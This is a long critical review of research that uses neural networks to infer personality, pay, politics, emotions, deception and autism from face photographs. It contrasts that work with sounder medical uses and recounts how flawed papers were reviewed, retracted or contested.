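Photographs of faces contain a little information about personality, politics and pay. The best models can tell which of two people is more conscientious or more liberal somewhat more often than chance, and their scores are weakly related to the jobs people get. These results are the strongest of their kind because the researchers used people's own answers as labels, which avoids the problems with arrest records and strangers' impressions, and one team photographed everyone under the same conditions. But a score can predict something without measuring the quality it is named after. A score called "extraversion" could predict pay because employers prefer certain faces, even if people with those faces are no more outgoing than anyone else.

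### Personality from uploaded photographs

For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues recruited Russian-speaking adults through advertisements on social networks, offering them a free personality report. The team scored the volunteers on the Big Five traits from their answers to 75 questions about themselves, and told them to upload photographs of their faces, looking straight at the camera in good light, with a neutral expression and no make-up. After removing careless answers, celebrity pictures, obvious expressions and heads turned too far to one side, the team had 31,367 photographs of 12,447 people.

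Kachur and colleagues used one neural network to reduce each photograph to 128 numbers that help tell people apart, and another to predict the five traits from those numbers. They trained separate versions for men and women, and tested them on 505 men and 740 women left out of the training. On average, the predictions correlated at 0.243 with the volunteers' own answers.

A simple formula turns a correlation into the chance of ranking two people correctly. Take two people at random. The model ranks them correctly if the one with the higher predicted score also has the higher questionnaire score. If the scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the probability of this is

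0.5 + arcsin(*r*) / π

For *r* = 0.243, this gives 0.5 + 0.245 / 3.142, or about 58 per cent, the figure that Kachur and colleagues report. The results for each trait were:

| Trait | Correlation, men | Correlation, women | Pairs ranked correctly, men | Pairs ranked correctly, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.34 | 62% | 61% |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.28 | 57% | 59% |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.24 | 57% | 58% |
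| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.27 | 56% | 59% |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 56% | 54% |

Kachur and colleagues point out that strangers who rate someone's personality do about as well or worse, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.29. They also concede that a photograph "can hardly replace traditional personality measures". With a correlation of 0.243, even the best use of the predictions would reduce the typical error by only 3 per cent compared with guessing that everyone is average. The team's own predictions had larger errors than that guess, because the calculation scaled them to vary as much as the real scores.

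The volunteers took or chose their own pictures, so the study has the same problem as the work on dating profiles. Kachur and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate face shape from camera angle, slight expressions or make-up worn despite the instructions. The instructions may even have helped the model predict conscientiousness, the trait it predicted best, because conscientious people are more likely to find good light, face the camera and take off make-up when asked.

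### The pay of 96,000 business graduates

Kachur's team later retrained its model on 128,453 people. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues applied the retrained model to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who graduated from leading American business schools between 2000 and 2023, and called the resulting scores the "Photo Big 5". The graduates did not take a personality test themselves, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the Photo Big 5 researchers teach.

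For each outcome, such as starting pay, the researchers worked out which combination of the five scores went with better results. They then compared the fifth of people who came out best on that combination with the fifth who came out worst. The table shows the gap in pay in the first job after graduation, as the researchers allowed for more and more other factors:

| Factors allowed for | Men | Women |
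|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Also race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Also attractiveness and features of the image | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Also age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Also business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

Software estimated the features of the image, which included expression, glasses, blur, apparent age and signs of digital editing. The scores also predicted school rank and time spent in a first job. Men whose scores put them in the top fifth for each outcome had attended schools ranked about three places higher and stayed 20 per cent longer in their first job. For women, the differences were about seven places and 37 per cent. In records from several top schools, the scores predicted men's pay equally well whether or not the researchers allowed for grades and test scores.

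Guenzel and colleagues compare the pay gap with racial gaps in the same data. Black men started on 3.5 per cent less than otherwise similar White men, a smaller gap than the 4.3 per cent between the top and bottom fifths of scores. Among women the racial gap was larger, at 7.3 per cent. The comparison overstates the power of the scores, because it compares the two ends of a scale designed to fit pay with the average difference between two groups.

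A pay gap of 4 or 5 per cent between the top and bottom fifths corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03, by a rough calculation from the reported spread of pay. Someone who saw only the scores of two otherwise similar graduates would pick the better-paid one about 51 per cent of the time. Guenzel and colleagues accept that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, but reply that employers rely on other weak predictors, such as the rank of a candidate's school. But the school was a much better predictor than the face. Adding it to the analysis of men's pay raised the share of variation explained from 10 to 20 per cent.

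The evidence on later pay rises is weaker still. Over five years, the gap in pay growth between the top and bottom fifths was 2.2 per cent for men and 2.4 per cent for women. But the researchers chose the combination of scores that best fitted the same people's pay, so even meaningless scores would have produced a gap, typically of 2 or 3 per cent judging by the reported margins of error.

The pay figures are also estimates. Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, calculates them from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study therefore shows that the scores weakly predict what kind of job people get, but it cannot show whether they predict who earns more among colleagues doing the same job.

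### Whether the scores measure personality

Some evidence suggests that the photo scores reflect personality. In earlier questionnaire research, conscientious people did better in education and extraverts did worse, while both traits went with better performance at work. The photo scores mostly show the same pattern. They are also fairly stable. Guenzel and colleagues had second photographs of 273 graduates, taken eight years earlier on average, and the two sets of scores clearly agreed.

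The size of the effect is plausible too. If the photo scores are related to pay only through personality, the correlations multiply, as in the earlier example of trustworthy looks and honesty. The scores have a correlation of 0.24 with personality, so a correlation of 0.03 with pay would require personality to have a correlation of about 0.12 with pay, which would not be surprising.

But any lasting feature of a person's appearance would also give stable scores, whether or not it had anything to do with personality. And the five scores are not related to one another as the five traits are. The next table compares men in the two studies. It shows the correlations between pairs of traits in the volunteers' own answers, in the predictions that Kachur's team made for volunteers, and in the Photo Big 5:

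| Pair of traits | Volunteers' answers | Predictions for volunteers | Photo Big 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| Agreeableness and extraversion | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.40 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | −0.12 | −0.40 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion and openness | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.74 |

In the Russian volunteers' own answers, conscientious men tended to be agreeable. Among the American business graduates, men who scored high on conscientiousness tended to score low on agreeableness. Some change is expected because the two groups differ and the model had been retrained, but changes this large make it doubtful that a high "conscientiousness" score means the same thing in both groups. The women's scores were more consistent, although the correlation between extraversion and neuroticism changed from −0.40 in the volunteers' answers to 0.24 in the Photo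 Big 5.

The men's agreeableness score also seems to have reflected age and looks. When Guenzel and colleagues adjusted only for graduation year and race, a score one standard deviation higher went with 3.5 per cent more pay. Adjusting for attractiveness and features of the image reduced this to 1.2 per cent, and adjusting for age at graduation reduced it to 0.1 per cent. Other effects of appearance may remain, because an analysis can only adjust for what it measures well. For example, the researchers inferred race from names and photographs, and their estimates correlated at only 0.51 to 0.77 with the race students had reported in school records.

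### When employers act on looks

A personality score based on a person's face can predict pay because employers discriminate by appearance. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 graduates, half have faces that recruiters find confident, but the two halves are equally outgoing. Recruiters give well-paid jobs to 60 per cent of the confident-looking half and to 40 per cent of the others. A model that rates how confident a face looks will then predict pay, even in held-out data and among people with the same grades from the same school, but it will have no construct validity as a measure of extraversion. If employers started using the model because it predicts pay, confident-looking people would get even more of the good jobs, and the model would predict pay more accurately in later records.

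Something like this may be happening with the Photo Big 5. *When Does Beauty Pay?*, a study of appearance and careers, cites a 2015 experiment in which people's impressions of how dominant, trustworthy and attractive a face looked predicted how much pay they awarded managers. In the LinkedIn data, men whom software rated one standard deviation more attractive had 1.4 per cent higher starting pay. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for attractiveness, but not for how dominant, trustworthy or competent a face looks.

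In a revised version of the paper, which the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, Guenzel and colleagues report that people tend to enter occupations that value their Photo Big 5 traits, and earn more when those traits match the job. This could be because outgoing people, for example, choose sales and do well at it, or because sales managers hire people who look outgoing.

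Researchers could test these explanations by giving the graduates a personality questionnaire. If the photo scores still predicted pay among people with the same answers, the scores would probably reflect something other than personality. Researchers could also study careers in which the people who hire and promote workers have never seen their faces, since discrimination by looks could not explain a link between face and pay in those careers.

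The researchers write that they are not advocating judging job candidates by these scores. They call the practice statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", which means treating a person according to the average for people who share some feature. They note that a firm could adjust its software to give equal results for each race, but it would still be rejecting some White men because other men with similar faces had less desirable personalities. Candidates would also have less reason to work on their character, since the improvement might never show in their faces. Yet the abstract of the 2025 draft called the method "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", a claim left out of the 2026 abstract.

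Gizmodo, a technology news site, objected to the study because researchers had already debunked such attempts to judge people by their faces. Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim* mentions that critics had put the study by Kachur and colleagues on a list of about two dozen "ML-laundered" papers, meaning bad science that machine learning makes look respectable. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a writer for the economics blog Marginal Revolution said he had read the paper and was impressed, but that because this was machine learning, he could not explain in simple terms what the five traits were. An employer who used the scores would have the same difficulty explaining them to a rejected candidate.

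### Politics in profile pictures

Political orientation is easier to label than personality, because people can say whether they are liberal or conservative. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used the profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain who had reported their orientation on Facebook or a dating website. A face-recognition network turned each picture into 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression used these to predict whether the person was liberal or conservative.

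The model picked out the conservative 72 per cent of the time when shown one liberal and one conservative from the American dating site. People manage about 55 per cent in similar tasks. On Facebook the model scored 73 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for a prediction based on a 100-question personality test. Some of this accuracy came from age, sex and ethnicity, since older people, men and White people in the United States are more likely to be conservative. When Kosinski compared only people who matched on all three, overall accuracy fell to 69 per cent. Models trained on one website or country averaged 68 per cent on the others. That is a good external test, though people had chosen all the pictures for their profiles.

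Kosinski tested how much of the result came from self-presentation. The direction of the head alone predicted politics correctly 58 per cent of the time, and expression 57 per cent. Glasses and facial hair were almost useless. All these features together reached only 59 per cent, so the network was using something more. But he wrote that better measurements of expression, pose and similar features might "fully account for" the result, and that the result did not necessarily mean liberals and conservatives are born with different faces.

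Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, found one such additional cue in men's shirt collars. They trained a network on greyscale photographs of candidates in Danish local elections, cropped to the face in the usual way. It could tell left-wing men from right-wing men 65 per cent of the time. Heatmaps showed that it was using the collars, which were still visible at the bottom of the picture. With a tighter crop, accuracy fell to 61 per cent, the same as for women. The network was also more likely to class smiling candidates as right-wing, with a correlation between happiness and its predictions of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women.

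### Politics under laboratory conditions

The best answer to the objection about self-presentation came from a later experiment, which removed more of what people choose about their appearance than any earlier study in this debate. *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024) used photographs of 591 people, taken at a private American university. The participants put on black T-shirts, took off their jewellery, shaved any facial hair and wiped their faces until no make-up came off. They tied and pinned back their hair, sat upright at a fixed distance from the camera, breathed out and relaxed their faces. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person and cropped it.

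After the researchers had removed the influence of age, sex and ethnicity, the model's predictions still had a correlation of 0.22 with the participants' answers to five questions about politics. By the formula above, it would rank two people correctly 57 per cent of the time, which is about as good as a prediction from age, sex and ethnicity. The earlier study's result was equivalent to a correlation of 0.38, so predictions from the laboratory photographs were much less accurate than those from profile pictures. Self-presentation may explain the difference, but so may the amount of data, because the new model learned from only a few hundred faces instead of hundreds of thousands.

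Kosinski and colleagues then tried the model on official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians. The correlation between its predictions and their party was 0.13. This is low, but it is good evidence that some of the information is in the face itself, because the model could hardly have learned about smiles, beards or lighting from training pictures in which these were the same for everyone. The evidence is not conclusive, because voters and parties choose politicians partly by their looks, as Kosinski and colleagues say when they criticise earlier studies. If conservative voters prefer candidates with large jaws, conservative politicians will tend to have them even if conservative voters do not.

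The result for human judges is less convincing than it looks in the abstract, which reports a correlation of 0.21, almost the same as the model's. That was the highest value the researchers obtained when they averaged the answers of different numbers of judges, and it came from eleven judges for each of 145 faces. A single judge did no better than chance, with a correlation of 0.02. The correlation was 0.10 with eight judges and 0.02 with thirteen, though only 59 faces had that many.

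Only the size of the lower face stood out among the facial measurements. It tended to be larger in conservatives, and its correlation with politics was 0.14. Heatmaps also showed that the model used the eyebrows, the eyes, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip and the corners of the mouth. Some of these can still reflect choice or expression, because eyebrows can be plucked, which face wipes do not change, and the corners of the mouth can differ slightly even between people who are trying to look neutral.

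Ancestry is another possible explanation. The researchers classified people only as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". They got similar results among the Caucasian participants alone, but that group could include people of Irish, Italian and Jewish descent, who may differ on average in both their faces and their politics. The participants were also mostly liberal and about 22 years old, although the result for politicians suggests that the finding is not limited to them.

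Kosinski and colleagues suggest the same three causes for this link that Kosinski and Wang had suggested for links between face and character. One is that a person's way of life changes their face, for example through diet, alcohol or years of smiling. The experiment does not test any of the three. The paper's summary for the public nevertheless attributes the result to "inherent facial characteristics, which are largely beyond an individual's control", an explanation that would be wrong if diet and drinking were the cause.

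The experiment matters for privacy because even a plain passport-style photograph may reveal something about a person's politics. A government that used such a model to find opponents would make many mistakes, but it could apply the model to everyone in its files.

### The width of a face

Psychologists have also studied the *facial width-to-height ratio*, a single measurement that anyone can check, unlike the numbers inside a neural network. It is the distance between the cheekbones divided by the height of the middle of the face, usually measured from the upper lip to the brow or eyelid. A 2008 study found that men with higher ratios were more aggressive in laboratory experiments and in professional hockey games. Some researchers proposed that a wide face had evolved as a signal of strength and dominance.

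Other studies linked the ratio to ambition, deception and risk-taking, but these findings often failed to replicate. Kosinski reported in 2017 that the ratio did not predict how people described their own behaviour. Rasmussen and colleagues found that it was unrelated to their network's political predictions, and in 2024 Kosinski and colleagues found no link between the ratio and their participants' politics.

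Two studies reported in the news in September 2026 seem to conflict. *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test* (Petrova, 2026) describes one of them, an analysis of nearly 2,000 faces that found no meaningful difference between men and women in the ratio of facial width to height. Men's faces are wider, but their proportions are about the same as women's. Earlier researchers often failed to allow for body size and measured the height of the face in different ways. If the ratio hardly differs between the sexes, it is unlikely to have evolved as a signal of male dominance.

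*The shape of a leader's face* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Ross Miller, a political scientist. Miller measured photographs of 1,761 leaders from 174 countries who held office between 1947 and 2010. He found that leaders with wide faces were about three times as likely as those with narrow faces to start an international conflict in their first year in power. He controlled for military power, distance from rivals, democracy, and the leader's age and sex. He stressed that conflicts are rare, so tripling the probability "still leaves a pretty small probability". If 1 per cent of narrow-faced leaders started a conflict in their first year, for example, about 3 per cent of wide-faced leaders would.

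The two findings are compatible, because the study of 2,000 faces tested a theory about why the ratio should matter and Miller tested whether it predicts behaviour. But without the theory, Miller's result needs another explanation, and aggressive character is only one candidate. Dolan mentions research showing that people who feel threatened by other groups prefer leaders who look dominant. A country that expects a war may therefore choose a wide-faced leader, and the threat rather than the leader may then cause the war. This would also explain why the link is strongest in the first year. Researchers could check this by looking at leaders who took office unexpectedly, for example because a predecessor died, since the public did not choose them for their looks to suit a crisis.

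## Where else has the same kind of inference returned, and when is reading a face sound?

Researchers have also trained programs to detect emotions, lies and autism from faces. Expressions have some connection with feelings, but it is too loose to show what a particular person feels. Lie detectors have a poor record outside the laboratory, and a widely used collection of autism photographs came from websites, with diagnoses that nobody can check. Some medical uses are sounder. A photograph can help predict how long a cancer patient will live because illness changes the face, and hospitals can check the prediction against the date of death.

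### Feelings and expressions

Emotion-recognition software labels a picture of a face with a word such as "angry" or "happy". Lichtenberg called reading emotions from faces pathognomy and thought it had some merit. But the labels the software learns from are usually viewers' opinions. The makers of FER-2013, a popular training set, searched Google for pictures matching emotion words and had people remove the wrong ones. Nobody asked the people in the pictures how they felt. A model trained on such labels learns which faces look angry to viewers, so its users must assume that people who look angry are angry.

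This assumption dates back at least to Charles Darwin, who proposed that humans everywhere express emotions in the same way. In the 1960s, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen began testing this for anger, disgust, happiness, fear, sadness and surprise. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* cites several supporting studies, including one that found significant agreement across 27 countries about which expression goes with which emotion. Defenders of these "basic emotions", whose view *When You're Smiling* summarises, hold that each emotion has a typical facial pattern, and that people depart from it because they suppress their feelings or follow the customs of their culture.

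In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a review of the evidence, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions of the same emotion vary between cultures, situations, and people in the same situation. One expression can also accompany several emotions or none, as when someone scowls in concentration.

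The second problem is worse for software than the first. Suppose an office worker is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 30 per cent of those, or 15 times. If she also scowls in 5 per cent of the other 950 moments, she scowls about 48 times when she isn't angry. A program that detected scowls perfectly and reported anger each time would be wrong about three times out of four.

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues defended the value of expressions in the same journal. They agreed that six emotions and six matching faces were too few, but argued that people reliably distinguish dozens of emotions when researchers also consider the voice and the body. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that expressions carry little information, but it does not justify a program that analyzes only a face and chooses from a short list. The older explanation, that people hide their feelings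 or follow local customs, doesn't justify it either, because the program cannot detect when they are doing so.

Later experiments have mostly supported Barrett's side. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Other people had rated the scenarios for 13 kinds of emotion. The actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Viewers' judgements of the faces also changed when they read the scenarios. Actors may avoid obvious expressions, so this is weaker evidence about spontaneous feelings. But many of the photographs in earlier research were posed too, often by people with no training.

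*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* tested whether hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania see the same emotions in faces as other people do. Its two studies found little evidence that they do, which the paper explains by proposing that people learn what facial movements mean from their culture. If so, the agreement across 27 countries may partly reflect shared learning. Even if everyone agreed on which emotion a face showed, that would not establish that the person felt it.

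Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, describe a third theory, in which separate parts of an expression reflect separate judgements about an event, such as whether it is unexpected. Observers infer these judgements first, then the emotion. The dispute continues, as Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) note in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*. But none of the three theories holds that a still picture is enough to identify a feeling in someone who may be hiding it. A program can fairly report that a person is smiling, but an employer who wants to know whether the person is happy needs other evidence. The European Union now forbids most use of emotion recognition at work and in schools.

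### Lies on instruction

Researchers who study lying can get better labels than an arrest record or a viewer's opinion, because they can tell volunteers when to lie. Kento Tsuchiya, Ryo Hatano and Hiroyuki Nishiyama did this in a study aimed at detecting deception in remote job interviews. They asked people to describe images, sometimes falsely, and recorded their pulse, blinking, and eyebrow, eye and mouth movements. Their model was highly accurate, but Andrews and colleagues point out that the study had only four participants. According to PsyPost's *Decoding lies with AI*, the researchers had difficulty collecting detailed data from more people.

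Recording four people for longer does not solve this problem. If people give themselves away in different ways, the number of people recorded matters more than the length of the recordings. A method that works on only half the population would still work on all four members of a random group one time in sixteen.

The lies were also unlike those an interviewer would want to catch. A volunteer told to misdescribe a picture has done nothing wrong and has little to lose. One applicant may be lying to get the job, and another may be honest but terrified. A model that has learned the signs of mental effort or stress from the volunteers could easily confuse the two.

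More recent work is more careful and reports lower accuracy. *Deception Detection Using Multimodal Machine Learning* (2025) studied pairs of people in Scandinavia and reached at most 71 per cent accuracy. That result required combining the faces and speech of both people in each pair, so it is not evidence that the liar's face alone would have been enough.

The European Union nevertheless paid for a trial of face-based lie detection at its borders. In the iBorderCtrl project, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software analysed small movements of their faces. In an early test with about 30 volunteers, some of whom were told to lie, the software was correct about three-quarters of the time. Most people at a real border tell the truth. If one traveller in a hundred lies and the software correctly classifies 75 per cent of liars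 and 75 per cent of honest people, it will flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest people among 10,000 travellers.

A journalist from The Intercept tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary in 2019. She answered 16 questions honestly, and it classed four of her answers as lies. One traveller's results cannot establish an error rate, but the early test gave reason to expect false alarms like these.

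People are poor at detecting lies, so the software has little human skill to copy. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, advised limiting the funds for a programme in which airport officers watched passengers for signs of stress and deception, because it found no good evidence that the method worked. Automated systems look for many of the same signs, such as averted eyes, blinking and fleeting expressions, and they become less reliable in live use.

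A machine could still find a cue that people miss. To show this, its developers would need to test it on new people telling lies that matter to them, and have independent proof of who lied. This proof is hard to get at a border, where officials may never learn whether a traveller they let through was telling the truth.

### Autism and "abnormality"

Kabir and colleagues sorted faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" without explaining the labels. They justified the project by saying that facial expression "reflects our mental activities", and proposed uses in surveillance and the early detection of mental illness. Yet the categories have little in common. Addiction concerns drug use, criminality depends partly on the law, and autism is a condition that begins in early development. If the labels came from search terms, as Andrews and colleagues suspect, the faces in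 each category were grouped only because a search engine had returned them for the same word.

Other researchers have used a collection of more than 2,900 photographs of children, half labelled autistic and half not. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* describes how Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, assembled it in 2019. He downloaded the photographs from "websites devoted to the subject of autism" and put them on Kaggle, a site where people share data for machine learning. At least 90 publications cite some version of the collection, and publishers have since retracted dozens of them.

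Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that she was "completely horrified" when she saw how Piosenka had made the collection. Nobody knows who the children are, so nobody can confirm which of them are autistic. A child pictured on an autism website may be an autistic child's sibling or a stock-photo model. Piosenka told critics on Kaggle that the pictures were already public and that he wanted to encourage early detection and treatment. But parents who put a picture online have not agreed to its use in research, and early detection requires correct labels.

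Bishop also objected that the children's poses, lighting and expressions varied so much that any real difference between their faces would be harder to find. This is true if the variation is the same in both groups, but if it differs between them, a network can use it as a shortcut to high accuracy. Such a difference is likely here. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* quotes the publisher's head of research integrity as saying that the pictures of the other children came from across the internet. Hashemi and Hall's criminality study had the same fault.

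Experts differ on whether autism could show in the face. Andrews and colleagues write that, according to the best medical knowledge, autistic people's faces do not differ in form from anyone else's. Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, considers the question valid because the face and the brain develop at about the same time before birth, so a difference in one might accompany a difference in the other. She and Bishop agree that facial features cannot be used to diagnose autism, which clinicians identify from behaviour. Alvares says researchers looking for a small average difference would need a large set of photographs taken under controlled conditions, with consent and a confirmed diagnosis for each autistic child. Piosenka's collection meets none of these conditions.

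### Genetic syndromes and survival with cancer

Doctors have long used faces to help recognise genetic syndromes. In Down syndrome, for example, an extra copy of chromosome 21 affects the growth of both the face and the brain, and a laboratory can count the chromosomes without seeing the face. Yaron Gurovich and colleagues trained a program on about 17,000 photographs of patients with more than 200 syndromes. They reported in 2019 that the correct syndrome was among its first ten suggestions for 91 per cent of 502 test images. Doctors can use the suggestions to decide which genetic tests to consider, and the tests can show that a suggestion is wrong. Because all the patients in the test had a syndrome, the result does not show how well the program would pick out affected children in a school.

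The most thorough recent study, *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, concerns cancer. Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than 40 million unlabelled faces by hiding parts of each picture and making the network fill them in. They then trained it to rank 34,389 patients from Harvard-affiliated hospitals in Boston by how long they survived, using photographs taken around the time of radiotherapy. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in October 2026.

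Haugg and colleagues tested this survival model on about 3,800 other patients from the same hospitals. In 72 per cent of comparisons between two patients, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died first. Rice (2026) reports in *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death* that 64 of the 122 patients with scores above 0.9 died within 90 days, compared with 20 of the 975 with scores below 0.1.

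Much of this reflects facts a doctor would already know. Patients whose cancer had spread got higher scores, for example. Before adjustment, each rise of 0.1 in the score went with a 32 per cent higher death rate. The figure fell to 17 per cent when Haugg and colleagues allowed for age, sex, ethnicity, cancer site and several features of the treatment. They did not list the cancer's stage among these factors, but they did include whether doctors were aiming for a cure, which partly reflects the stage.

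They then tested the model on 4,892 patients in Maastricht, the Netherlands. The score still predicted survival after adjustment, but each rise of 0.1 was associated with only a 9 per cent higher death rate. The patients and the adjustments differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a test in another country, with different staff and cameras, is much better evidence than any of the criminality studies offered.

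This study differs from those in both what it claims and how the researchers tested it. The label is the outcome itself, time until death, whereas an arrest is only a proxy for criminality. Staff at the same clinics photographed all the patients during routine care, whether they died soon or lived for years. The link between face and survival also has a plausible cause, because advanced illness wastes the flesh of the face. Physicians have recognised the sunken look of dying patients since Hippocrates, and the model relied mainly on the area below the eyes and around the bridge of the nose. If tiredness or untidy hair also affected the predictions, that would matter less than it did for sexual orientation, because the researchers make no claim about inborn traits.

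Reading a face can be unsound even when the subject is medical. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer*, compared photographs of cancer patients with faces from MegaAge, a public collection. They matched the two groups by age and sex and removed the backgrounds, but the photographs of patients and controls still came from different sources. Their network could therefore have learned to tell the groups apart by lighting or camera.

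### Whether a face has a biological age

Haugg and colleagues' second model estimates "biological age", meaning how far a person's body has aged, which may differ from their age in years. Unlike death, biological age is a construct. The researchers trained the model on people's actual ages and interpreted the gap between its estimate and a patient's actual age as a sign of faster or slower ageing. Some of that gap is error. The model's estimates were off by 5.1 years on average in a public collection. The gap alone identified which of two patients would die first only 57 per cent of the time.

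The source of the photographs may have affected the estimates of an earlier model from the same group. *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs* (Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained mainly on pictures of actors, politicians and other well-known people. Its estimates averaged 4.8 years above actual age for cancer patients, but only 0.35 years above it for presumably healthy people in a public collection. The model also overestimated the age of clinic patients who had benign tumours or a very early, non-invasive breast condition, by a median of 3.4 years, compared with 4.6 for the cancer patients. Most of the apparent ageing was therefore present without invasive cancer, and might come from other ill health or from the difference between a hospital snapshot and a public portrait.

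The newer model has a similar problem. It estimated the median patient to be 1.1 years older than their actual age in Boston and 4.4 years older in Maastricht. Dutch patients may really have aged more, but cameras and lighting could also explain the difference. A single photograph also seems to miss some visible signs of age. *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* found that a model could predict age almost as accurately from the side of a face as from the front, and more accurately from both views together.

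Age estimates can also be badly wrong for people unlike those in the training pictures. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that a commercial system placed some adults with Down syndrome in age ranges such as 3 to 9.

Comparing two photographs of the same patient avoids some of these difficulties, because lasting features such as bone structure stay the same. Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) describes a study of 2,276 patients photographed at two courses of radiotherapy. Among those treated again within a year, patients whose faces had aged fastest survived a median of 4.1 months, and those whose facial ageing had slowed survived 6.5. Among those with two to four years between treatments, the medians were 15.2 and 36.5 months. This is better evidence that the model detects a change in health, but that change could be the progress of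 the cancer rather than ageing.

### What a doctor could do with the score

Bontempi and colleagues tested whether their model helped doctors predict which of 100 patients with incurable cancer would be alive after six months. From a photograph alone, the participants had an AUC of 0.61. Adding the patient's medical chart raised this to 0.74, and adding a computer model's prediction raised it to 0.80. The computer model alone scored 0.81. It combined the face estimate with about ten medical facts, such as the number of hospital admissions. The improvement could have come largely from better use of those facts, so the experiment does not show how much the face contributed.

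No trial has yet shown that patients do better when doctors use these tools. Haugg and colleagues call for such trials, and acknowledge that their patients all came from cancer clinics, mainly in Western countries. Mass General Brigham's *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026) announces a research study in which anyone can upload a photograph to the group's website and receive a face age. The result is not a forecast for a healthy visitor, and *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images* (2025) notes that the original FaceAge does not estimate how many years a person has left.

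Even the date of death is not completely independent of the face, because doctors already judge patients partly by their appearance when deciding how much treatment they can stand. Raymond Mak, a leader of the research, suggests that biologically older patients might receive a gentler course of treatment. That could spare a frail person useless suffering. But if the estimate is wrong and the stronger treatment would have worked, the patient may die sooner, and the hospital's records will then seem to confirm the model's estimate. Researchers can guard against this by randomly assigning doctors to see or not see the estimate, then comparing how long and how well their patients live.

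## How did these papers pass review, and what happened to them afterwards?

Two of the best-known papers never passed peer review, the process in which an editor asks specialists to judge a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Wu and Zhang posted theirs online themselves, and the publisher Springer rejected the one from Harrisburg University. Reviewers approved the studies by Hashemi and Hall, by Wang and Kosinski and by Safra's team, along with dozens of papers on detecting autism from photographs of children. Judging by the published papers, many reviewers did not check carefully enough where the photographs and labels came from. When publishers looked again after complaints, they sometimes considered only ethics approval and did not address the scientific errors.

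### The Harrisburg announcement

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that two professors and a graduate student had developed software that could identify criminals from just a photograph of the face. The university claimed 80 per cent accuracy "with no racial bias" and intended the software to help police prevent crime, according to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*. One of the researchers, Jonathan Korn, was a former New York police officer. The university also said that Springer would publish the paper.

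After harsh criticism, the university took the announcement down. Nathaniel Ashby, another of the researchers, said they would draft a new one to address the concerns. VentureBeat found the new announcement identical to the old one, and Ashby declined to answer questions about how the paper had changed. By late June the university had deleted the announcement again, according to Machine Learning Times' *An Algorithm That 'Predicts' Criminality Based on a Face Sparks a Furor* (2020).

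The Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of researchers, wrote an open letter to Springer dated 22 June. More than 1,000 people soon signed it. Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality* reports about 1,700 signatures, including those of professors at Harvard and MIT. The signatories wanted Springer to withdraw its offer of publication and explain how it had evaluated the paper. They also asked it to condemn "the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality" and to admit that it had encouraged such research. Finally, they wanted all publishers to refuse similar studies in future.

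The signatories argued that no system could predict criminality without racial bias, "because the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased". American police and courts treat people of colour more harshly than white people in similar situations, so their records reflect that difference. This is a strong argument against any classifier trained on arrests or convictions, but a weaker one against a classifier trained on a confidential survey of offending. The third demand was also very broad. A publisher who took it literally might have rejected even Goring's study, which used prison records to test Lombroso's theory and refuted it.

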